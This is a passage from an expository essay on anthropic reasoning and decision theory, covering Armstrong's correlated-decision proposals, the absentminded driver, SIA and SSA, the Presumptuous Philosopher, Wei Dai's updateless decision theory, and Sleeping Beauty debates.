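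Armstrong justified the rule with an imaginary procedure called a dictator filter. Each of *N* people makes a decision in secret. Someone opens one at random, discards the rest, and alters everyone's memory so that they all believe they made the opened decision. Anyone who knows about the filter should expect her decision to count with probability 1/*N*. But if the decisions are bound to match, the filter changes nothing. Armstrong inferred that people with perfectly correlated decisions should reason as if the filter were in place.

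Armstrong combined the rule with SIA. In the room puzzle, a copy in a green room keeps her 90% confidence in heads but divides the result by the number of deciders:

0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2 = 0.60 − 2.60 = −$2.

On average 10 copies wake in green rooms, which brings the total back to −$20. The rule works because SIA multiplies the weight of each coin outcome by the number of deciders and the CDP then divides by the same number, leaving each outcome with its original weight of ½.

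SilasBarta, another LessWrong commenter, thought Armstrong had gone wrong at the start. If everyone is certain to decide as you do, then you are deciding for the whole group, so your chance of being the dictator should be 100%. He also asked whether the filter argument would apply equally to people whose decisions are uncorrelated, since after the filter they too believe that their own vote decided the outcome. Armstrong replied that they know in advance that their vote has only one chance in *N* of doing so, and that the altered memories were not essential.

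SilasBarta's first point is good. The filter doesn't change the outcome, but it does change the effect of each person's decision, because no decision is ignored without it. However, a copy who accepts SilasBarta's figure and keeps her 90% confidence arrives at +$5.60 again. The 1/*N* is better understood as a correction for SIA's extra weight than as a probability.

### Sharing the credit

Dai asked whether the principle could be made precise enough to apply mechanically. He also pointed out that the number of deciders in the driver problem varies, since a driver who leaves at the first exit never makes a second decision. Armstrong answered on 26 September with *Correlated decision making*, which drops the dictator and assigns credit instead. If an outcome requires *N* correlated decisions, each decision gets 1/*N* of the credit. The rule multiplies each decider's credit by the probability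 that the decision takes place and adds the results.

Reaching either home or the motel takes two decisions, so a driver at the first exit gets half of 4*p* − 3*p*², and a driver at the second gets half of 4 − 3*p*. The first decision always happens and the second happens with probability *p*, so the total is 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as in the plan.

Armstrong extended the method to Newcomb's problem, where he treated the prediction and the choice as two correlated decisions. For a predictor who is right with probability *p*, he split the problem into a case where the two always match and a case where they never do. If the closed box may hold $*X* and the other box holds $1,000, taking only the closed box is worth $*pX*, and taking both is worth $(1,000 + (1 − *p*)*X*).

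Dai replied that the equal split was arbitrary. You could give all the credit to the first decision or all of it to the last, and the total would be the same. With *p* = 2/3, the driver's figures are:

| Who gets the credit | Credit at the first exit | Credit at the second exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 + (2/3 × 1) = 4/3 |
| The first decision | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 + (2/3 × 0) = 4/3 |
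| The last decision | 0 | 2 | 0 + (2/3 × 2) = 4/3 |

Any split that adds up to one gives this total, so Dai concluded that "contribution" added complexity without apparent benefit. He also noted that the weights, 1 and *p*, do not sum to one, so the calculation is not an expected utility. The calculation also does not use the probability of being at the first exit, so it is no better than UDT at satisfying the intuition that this probability should matter.

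Armstrong said he had noticed the equivalence and chosen the simplest version. He described the total as a sum of expected utilities, one for each driver. He agreed that if UDT gave the same answers, his approach had no advantage over it, though some people might find it easier to think about.

He went further in a later post, writing that he had "come full circle" after looking for a new theory of anthropics and had realised that UDT already contained one. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) developed from this view.

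### Probabilities that fit the plan

The exchange left open whether any probability of being at the first exit leads to the planning-optimal answer. Two ways of assigning that probability lead to it, but each needs a different decision theory.

SIA works with causal decision theory, under which the driver takes his choice at the other exit as given. The formula for this case shows that his payoff changes by (4 − 6*c*)/(1 + *c*) for each unit of *b*. The slope of the original plan, 4*p* − 3*p*², is 4 − 6*c* when *p* = *c*. Since 1 + *c* is positive, the two have the same sign, so the driver wants to change his policy at an exit only if a small change would also have improved the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every planning-optimal policy passes this test whenever the correlated deciders are exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restated this result in *Can CDT rationalise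 the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* and noted that other policies may pass too.

The test can't always find the best policy because a slope doesn't show what policies further away are worth. In one of Dai's examples, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should always continue. But if he expects always to leave, he is certain that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he continued he would leave at the second and get 0. He therefore leaves and gets 1. Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy". Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the test, although it is worth 7/8, less than any other policy.

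SSA works with evidential decision theory, under which the driver assumes that he makes the same choice at both exits. He gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and divides this equally among the exits he sees on it. A trip home has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so he assigns half of that to each of its two exits. When he adds up the payoffs, he counts each successful trip twice at half weight and gets 4*p* − 3*p*² again. The driver who chose 0.53 went wrong by combining SIA with the evidential assumption, so he counted each successful trip twice without halving its weight.

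Schwarz derived the same agreement in 2008 and concluded that the paradox arises only for thirders. But suppose the driver is about to toss a coin with a 2/3 chance of telling him to continue, and he learns that he is at the first exit. Schwarz's solution requires him to believe, oddly, that the chance of continuing is now only 1/2. Double-halfers avoid this by keeping the chance at 2/3, but they must give up ordinary conditioning.

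The choice of reference class also matters here. In the room puzzle, SSA gives −$20 only if the class contains just the copies in green rooms. If it contains all 20 copies, waking in a green room raises the probability of heads to 90%, and the evidential calculation gives +$5.60. With the narrow class, a person who draws a green marble in Psy-Kosh's version must keep their belief about the bucket at 50%, which is hard to accept.

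*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) used the double-halfing form of SSA and showed that the causal and evidential combinations accept the same policies when nobody faces the same decision twice in one run. Neither combination handles every case where choices made on different evidence are correlated. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a game with two similar kinds of waking, in which a halfer's choice at one is evidence about her choice at the other. If she follows evidential decision theory, she picks an option worth 4/3 on average instead of one worth 2.

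Dai later ranked the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's choices. Causal decision theory with SIA may fail to coordinate even copies who observe the same thing. Evidential decision theory with SSA coordinates those copies but not copies who observe different things, and UDT1.1 coordinates both. He also called SSA's step of splitting up a history's probability and adding it back together "just a null operation", much as he had said of Armstrong's credit. Caspar Oesterheld, who had generalised the SSA result, agreed that the step has no mathematical purpose and only gives the agent beliefs about where it is.

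Some people want such beliefs for their own sake. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for keeping SIA, even though it combines badly with evidential decision theory, because a belief can have an independent justification. On that view, the driver's 1/(1 + *p*) may be a justified belief that he should not use in this way.

### Whether the driver learns something

The philosopher Silvia Milano and the game theorist Andrés Perea defend 0.53. In their view, the driver learns something when he sees an exit, so he has good reason to depart from the plan. They distinguish two periods of the trip and three possible destinations, which gives six possible situations. Seeing an exit rules out one of these, the second period of a trip on which he left at the first exit. If the two periods of each trip start out equally likely, ordinary conditioning then gives the formula that peaks at about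 0.53.

Their answer depends on counting time on the dangerous road as a moment at which the driver might have found himself. They acknowledge that the answer is 2/3 again if a trip ending there contains only the first period. They reject this option because it exposes the driver to a Dutch strategy, a set of bets offered at different times that is certain to lose him money. In their model, only a driver who updates as they recommend is safe from such a strategy.

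Their bets, however, include one offered again at every exit. Probabilities that count exits suit such a bet, but the drive itself pays only once. A driver who sets out with a 2/3 coin and accepts their reasoning would pay a small fee at an exit to exchange it for a 0.53 coin, and the exchange would lower his average earnings even before the fee. Milano and Perea recognise a related difficulty. They find that if the driver could bind himself in advance, neither commitment would be rational, because he would later regret committing to 2/3, and committing to 0.53 would be irrational at the time.

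### Recent work on imperfect recall

In game theory, a player who forgets earlier information or choices has imperfect recall. Absentmindedness is a special case in which a player cannot tell whether the same decision has already come up, and some current work excludes it. The algorithms in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assume that players always know how many actions have taken place. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies the driver's problem to someone who must accept or reject a series of offers. As in the driver problem, the strategy that is best in advance is still best when an offer arrives.

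Cooper and colleagues extended the causal result to predictors and to people who merely reason alike. Their method develops Finney's 2002 suggestion that the subject of Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's advance run. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who must decide twice, with amnesia in between. She models each of the twin's decisions as depending on three simulations of herself, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies then pass the causal test: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36 and cooperating with probability 0.88. The last is planning-optimal, and 0.36 is the worst policy of all. However, in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy can make another party's behaviour jump, no reasonable beliefs about location make causal decision theory compatible with the best plan.

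Dai's advice to compute the plan and follow it is easy to apply to two exits but not to large problems. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the planning-optimal strategy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny examples. The researchers therefore searched for strategies that pass the causal test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) had shown that every game of this kind has such a strategy. Their 61 test problems included simulated safety tests, in which an AI agent must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation or remember having been in one. A family of algorithms called regret matching, best known from two-player games such as poker, often found these strategies orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods. The strategies it found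 were worth at least as much as those from the gradient methods, though passing the causal test does not guarantee that a strategy is planning-optimal.

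## When a probability depends on what you value

Everyone who accepts the driver's payoffs can agree on his best plan. It is harder to agree when the number of copies depends on which theory of the universe is true, because people may differ over how much worse it is for many copies to suffer a loss than for one. In August 2002 Dai argued that this difference in values also affects how confident each person should be in each theory.

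### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Dai's example was Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. If T1 is true, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and if T2 is true, it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing else favours either theory, and the physicists plan a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely. SIA implies this, and Bostrom thought it absurd.

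Dai turned the story into a decision. If T1 is true, there is one of you, in charge of the experiment. If T2 is true, there are *N* = 1 trillion exact copies of you, each in charge of the same experiment. Running it costs each of you $1. If you skip it and assume T2 is true, you lose nothing if you are right, but more than $1 if T1 is true.

Suppose first that you choose for all the copies. Let one person's loss of $1 be one unit of harm, *V* the harm when all *N* copies lose $1 each, and *L* the harm of the larger loss under T1. With a prior weight of ½ on each theory, the expected harm is ½ × 1 + ½ × *V* if you run the experiment and ½ × *L* if you skip it. The two options are equally good when *L* = 1 + *V*.

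Now suppose that you choose as one person whose credence in T1 is *q*. Running the experiment costs you one unit whichever theory is true, and skipping it has an expected harm of *qL*. These are equal when *q* = 1/*L*. The two ways of thinking therefore recommend the same choice only if

*q* = 1/(1 + *V*).

Someone who thinks that *N* losses are *N* times as bad as one has *V* = *N*, which gives SIA's answer of 1/(1 + *N*). Someone who thinks that a trillion identical losses are no worse than one has *V* = 1 and a credence of ½. Someone who thinks they are 99 times as bad has a credence of 1%. Dai held that *V* could be anything from 1 to *N*, depending on how a person values identical copies, so no principle of rationality could fix *q*. He suspected that people find the philosopher absurd because they put *V* far below a trillion.

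Dai admitted that he had "cheated a bit" by assuming that losing $1 is equally bad for you under either theory. Let *d* be the harm of your own $1 loss if T2 is true. The two ways of thinking then agree when

*d* = *V* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

You can now keep *q* at ½ whatever your values are, but only if *d* = *V*, so that your own dollar matters as much as the dollars of all the copies together. Dai rejected this as completely unintuitive. You can also keep SIA's value of *q*, in which case *d* = *V*/*N*, an equal share of the total harm. He objected that with infinitely many copies, *q* and *d* would both be zero, which made no sense to him. The remaining option was to let the credence depend on values, which he found "somewhat unsatisfactory", though perhaps the best solution available.

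If the number of copies is finite, it is reasonable to assign each of them an equal share of the harm. A defender of SIA can therefore set *q* by counting observers and use *d* to express the judgement about value. Dai's framework of the same month had already allowed for this reply, since people could change their location probabilities and adjust their utilities to compensate, without changing any decision. The formula *q* = 1/(1 + *V*) constrains beliefs and values together, so someone who is surer of SIA than of any view about copies can use it to work out her values.

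The number of copies can also be irrelevant to a decision for a more ordinary reason. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, described a mad scientist who has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you win a game. He rolls a ten-sided die, and you guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. Counting one universe for each side of the die, 91 of your 100 instances are in the universe where it landed on 0, so treating yourself as a random draw from them makes you 91% confident of 0. But answering "not 0" supports your family in nine universes instead of one. The number of copies doesn't matter to what you want, because duplicating you does not duplicate your family.

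Finney replied that if the copies had days to grow apart, the thought that you were probably one of the 91 would be compelling, and you would still bet on "not 0". He therefore doubted that the case counted against the 91% probability. Dai asked why anyone should calculate a probability and then ignore it. But someone who keeps the 91% can use it by giving each of the 91 copies an equal share of the credit, as Armstrong later proposed. Answering "0" is then worth 0.91/91 = 0.01, and answering "not 0" is worth 0.09. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, pointed out that the problem would change if the scientist also duplicated the families, or if you wanted a reward only for yourself.

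### One death against a trillion dollars

In September 2009 Dai used UDT to revisit the philosopher example, this time with higher stakes. The experiment still costs $1. If people skip it and T1 is true, they build a power plant based on the wrong theory, and it explodes and kills someone.

A UDT agent does not update on the fact that it exists, so T1 and T2 keep their prior weights of ½. The difference in population instead affects the consequences of the agent's choice. Its decision procedure runs about a trillion times more often in the T2 worlds, and it gives the same answer everywhere. So for every person that skipping the experiment kills, it saves a trillion people $1 each. Someone who adds up small losses will skip it, while someone who thinks no number of one-dollar losses can outweigh a death will run it. Dai compared this with Yudkowsky's question of whether torturing one person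 is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people.

Dai concluded that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In a later comment he explained this with a bet that pays everyone $1 if T2 is true and costs everyone $1 if T1 is true. Accepting it amounts to transferring money from people in T1 worlds to people in T2 worlds. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, accepts because there are far more winners than losers. An average utilitarian, who divides the total by the number of people, is indifferent. Dai thought most people are drawn to both views, which would explain why SIA seems right in some thought experiments and wrong in others.

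Dai listed three responses. People with firm intuitions about belief and weak ones about morality can adjust their morality to fit, and people in the opposite position can adjust their beliefs. The third response is to deny that belief and morality should be so closely linked. Dai had wavered between the first two. The first had led him to argue that we should discount the value of individuals by a measure of complexity, and the second that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary. He wrote that he was not sure of the right answer.

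### Preferences and other worlds

Nesov found this unenlightening. He thought UDT corrects some mistakes in the usual decision theories but then "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai replied that we can still learn something from the link, because a strong argument for or against SIA would bear on what a person should prefer under UDT. This is a fair answer to Nesov's objection, but it doesn't help someone who has no firm view about either SIA or what to prefer.

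Another commenter said he would pay the $1 because he cared only about the world he was actually in. He took this to mean he rejected SIA. Dai answered with Counterfactual Mugging, where only someone who would pay Omega after heads can win the larger sum after tails. If you expect to face such offers, you want your future self to care about the branch that did not happen.

The mugging shows that caring only about the actual world can be a costly disposition, but it cannot show that someone who already has it, and has already seen heads, is making a mistake. Even if we accept the commenter's restriction, it does not settle the philosopher's problem. If T2 is true, all trillion people who pay $1 are in the actual world, and he still has to decide how much their losses matter.

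Nesov and Dai disagreed about a version in which Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks you for $100 if the digit is 0 and may pay you $10,000 if it is 1, and you can compute the digit before answering. Dai thought you should refuse if you find a 0. He reasoned that if the digit is really 1, Omega's simulation of you will compute a 1 and pay. Nesov replied that Omega works out what you would do if the digit were 0, so a person with Dai's policy gets nothing. On Nesov's reading, an agent has to care about outcomes that are mathematically impossible, which is much harder to accept than caring about a coin that could have landed the other way.

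### What a copied person would observe

Another objection is that some anthropic questions seem to have factual answers. One LessWrong commenter argued that if you go through many copying experiments in a row, you will observe some frequency of results, and your values cannot affect that frequency.

Dai replied with an example. In each round, experimenters make two copies of a subject, A, and call them B and C. All three guess "A" or "not A" without knowing their own labels. The experimenters then make a new copy of each person and give a cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly. Finally, they delete everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. The survivor remembers being A every time, but the new copies get two cakes a round if all three people guess "not A" and only one if all three guess "A".

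The commenter called this cheating, because deleting people also deletes their observations. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills you when it lands heads, your surviving selves will remember mostly tails, but you should still have expected heads half the time. Counting everyone who learns a label makes the frequency of "A" one-third, which agrees with the bet, but it requires an added rule about whom to count. An outsider can list every person and their memories, but that list alone doesn't determine which memories you should expect to have.

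*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a post from June 2018, offers a partial reconciliation. It describes a game without memory loss in which SSA and SIA recommend different choices. The player is a UDT agent that weights each copy's welfare by an average of the weights from the two rules. After many rounds, a copy whose memories are much more likely under SSA gets most of its weight from SSA and so follows SSA's recommendation, while copies whose memories fit SIA better follow SIA. Each copy behaves as if it had learned from experience which rule is correct. But both kinds of copy exist, and the agent's values had to include both rules from the start.

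### Whether the philosopher is right

The story counts against SIA only if the philosopher is wrong. One of Dai's commenters noted that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so a general bet on larger universes would have done well. Another replied that the Steady State theory, which implied a larger universe, lost to the Big Bang theory.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more systematic defence. He considers the result unpleasant but calls it a strong candidate for a "good bullet", a conclusion worth accepting because rejecting it leads to worse ones. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, which says that any population of excellent lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because the theories that avoid it have consequences they find worse. Carlsmith thinks SSA, with its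 unsettled reference classes, is in a similar position to those theories.

He also argues that the philosopher's reasoning is the same as the thirder's. Suppose experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. She should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a probability of ¼. If she then learns that it is not the Tuesday after heads, she should give the other three ⅓ each. In cosmology, the same reasoning makes the larger universe more likely in proportion to the number of people in your position.

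Carlsmith acknowledges that SIA has worse consequences than the presumptuous philosopher case. Someone can suggest that your cupboard hides an unimaginably large number of copies of you, and the number can grow faster than your doubts. SIA also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, but gives you no clear way to compare infinite universes. Dai had raised a similar worry in 2002. Carlsmith replies that expected utility theory and total utilitarianism have the same trouble with huge and infinite numbers, and people still find them useful.

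Carlsmith disagrees with Dai's approach and advises against throwing out the question of belief. He accepts that someone who worries about inconsistent plans can adopt an updateless decision theory. But selfish people and average utilitarians can still wonder whether they live in an infinite universe, and he does not want to add assumptions about ethics before answering them. This is Dai's third response, and it is persuasive for anyone who thinks there is a fact to discover. But it leaves open how they should act on the answer, since believing SIA can still lead to bad plans when combined with the wrong decision theory.

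### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong took the opposite approach in anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he first set out in 2011 and revised in 2017. ADT leaves out anthropic probabilities and requires a full account of what the copies want. He presents it as the anthropic version of UDT.

ADT starts from linkings, which are restrictions on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is self-confirming if the agents' belief in it makes it true. For example, two identical agents who believe that they will choose the same will do so. If they believe that they will choose differently, they still reason alike and choose the same, so that belief is false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would also accept it. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using only the probabilities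 that an outsider would assign.

Armstrong applied ADT to the ticket on tails that Beauty may buy at each waking. To treat selfishness, he used a variant in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. The possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and after heads the machine is equally likely to have created either. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she doesn't care what happens after heads if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists.

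| What she values | Value of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money, or total welfare | ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | 1/2 |
| Herself, psychologically | ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | 1/2 |
| Herself, physically | ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |

An average utilitarian who also cares about outsiders pays more. With one outsider her highest price is 4/7, with ten it is about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as their number grows. SSA's answer rises in the same way as the reference class includes more outsiders. Armstrong concluded that the reference class problem closely resembles a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism, where the right choice depends on which population you count.

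Armstrong applied the theory to a philosopher who has one counterpart in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If the philosopher is a total utilitarian, he will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong did not find this strange, since all the counterparts make the same bet and the philosopher cares about all their winnings. A selfish philosopher cares only about his own winnings, so he bets at even odds. But this holds only if his selfishness is psychological. A physically selfish philosopher ignores the smaller universe unless he is the one who exists there, so Armstrong's method gives him the same odds as the total utilitarian.

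The Doomsday argument gets similar treatment. Suppose an event X has a probability of ½ and would make the human population ten times as large as it would otherwise be. An unrelated event Y is equally likely. An average utilitarian chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. The ticket on X pays only when the population is large and £1 adds little to the average. The ticket on Y may pay when the population is small, so it is worth 5.5 times as much to her. She behaves as if she thought X unlikely, although she gives both events the same probability.

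### Selfish copies

The two kinds of selfishness point to a weakness that Dai had noticed in the first version of Armstrong's paper, which treated selfish agents like average utilitarians. Dai asked about a selfish Beauty who learns that she is in the first room and can buy a ticket on heads. Armstrong replied that she would have committed beforehand to paying up to 2/3, but would pay only up to 1/2 once she knew her room. Her limit drops because learning where she is changes what she wants as well as what she knows.

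Dai then imagined experimenters who toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Averaging over all 100 people gives that price. But if a selfish person averages only over those who heard what she heard, her gain after heads and her loss after tails have equal weight, and she will pay only up to 50 cents. The price depends on whom she counts as possibly herself, so a selfish person still has to choose a reference class.

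In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai considered three ways to design a selfish agent:

- It values only what it perceives, for example its own pleasure.
- It has a fixed utility function over the whole world, which contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

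UDT can handle the fixed function, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The other two designs are unstable. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist who values his own perceptions wants that copy to choose the two units for the other. Afterwards, the copy chooses the one unit for itself. The egoist would therefore change his values before the copying if he could. Agents with either unstable design also refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

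A commenter suggested that a brain needs no built-in description of itself because it can point to itself, just as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer holds there. This explains how people can be selfish, but a copy of the brain would contain the same pointer, which would then refer to someone else. Dai did not know whether people should freeze their selfish values, return to the values they had before their observations narrowed them, or keep a decision theory that seems irrational. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all.

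### Dai's later doubts

By September 2023 Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists among its open problems that UDT deals with selfish values only by assuming that agents have none, while humans seem to have them. Dai also questioned the idea that different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, asking "where are these preferences supposed to come from?" Few people have a considered view of how much worse a trillion identical losses are than one. If they form one by consulting their intuitions about probability, those intuitions still determine the answer.

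One commenter replied that it is always sensible to commit yourself to caring about your copies, so not doing so is irrational, like making plans you predictably abandon. Dai thought the commenter's wider theory was too undeveloped to change his mind. When they turned to the choice of a prior, he said that "subjective/arbitrary" would be a "pretty unsatisfying" answer, although he had been willing to consider it in 2009.

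He repeated his doubts in a March 2024 comment on *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a post by the LessWrong user Ape in the coat. The post defends the answer of 1/2 without referring to decisions. Ape in the coat argues that probability theory requires the basic outcomes of an experiment to exclude one another, but after tails Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. On this view, the only basic outcomes are heads and tails, and "today is Monday" has no well-defined probability.

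Dai wrote that similar thoughts had helped lead him to UDT. If the universe is large enough, everything that can happen does happen somewhere, so you learn from an observation only that someone with your memories made it, which you already knew. He had responded by choosing a whole policy instead of updating. But he was "far from satisfied with UDT, including as a solution to anthropic reasoning", and wanted to know whether his correspondent had found another approach.

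Ape in the coat proposed abandoning indexical uncertainty and keeping to ordinary probability. Dai objected that in a quantum universe the coin lands both ways in different branches, so if events mean only that something happens somewhere, then heads, tails, Monday and Tuesday all have probability 1. Ape in the coat answered that you can treat your branch as a random draw because branches do not affect one another, while the Monday and Tuesday wakings belong to one sequence. Dai asked what would change if the experimenters prevented anything Beauty did on Monday from affecting Tuesday. Ape in the coat replied that nothing would, since after tails one waking always follows the other.

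Under this answer, the probability depends on whether the two experiences belong to one person in sequence or to separate people. Ape in the coat recommended a different model for a person copied into two rooms. The rules of probability do not justify this distinction, so it needs a separate defence. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, set up a framework that obeys the standard axioms of probability and can be used to compare the main competing approaches precisely.
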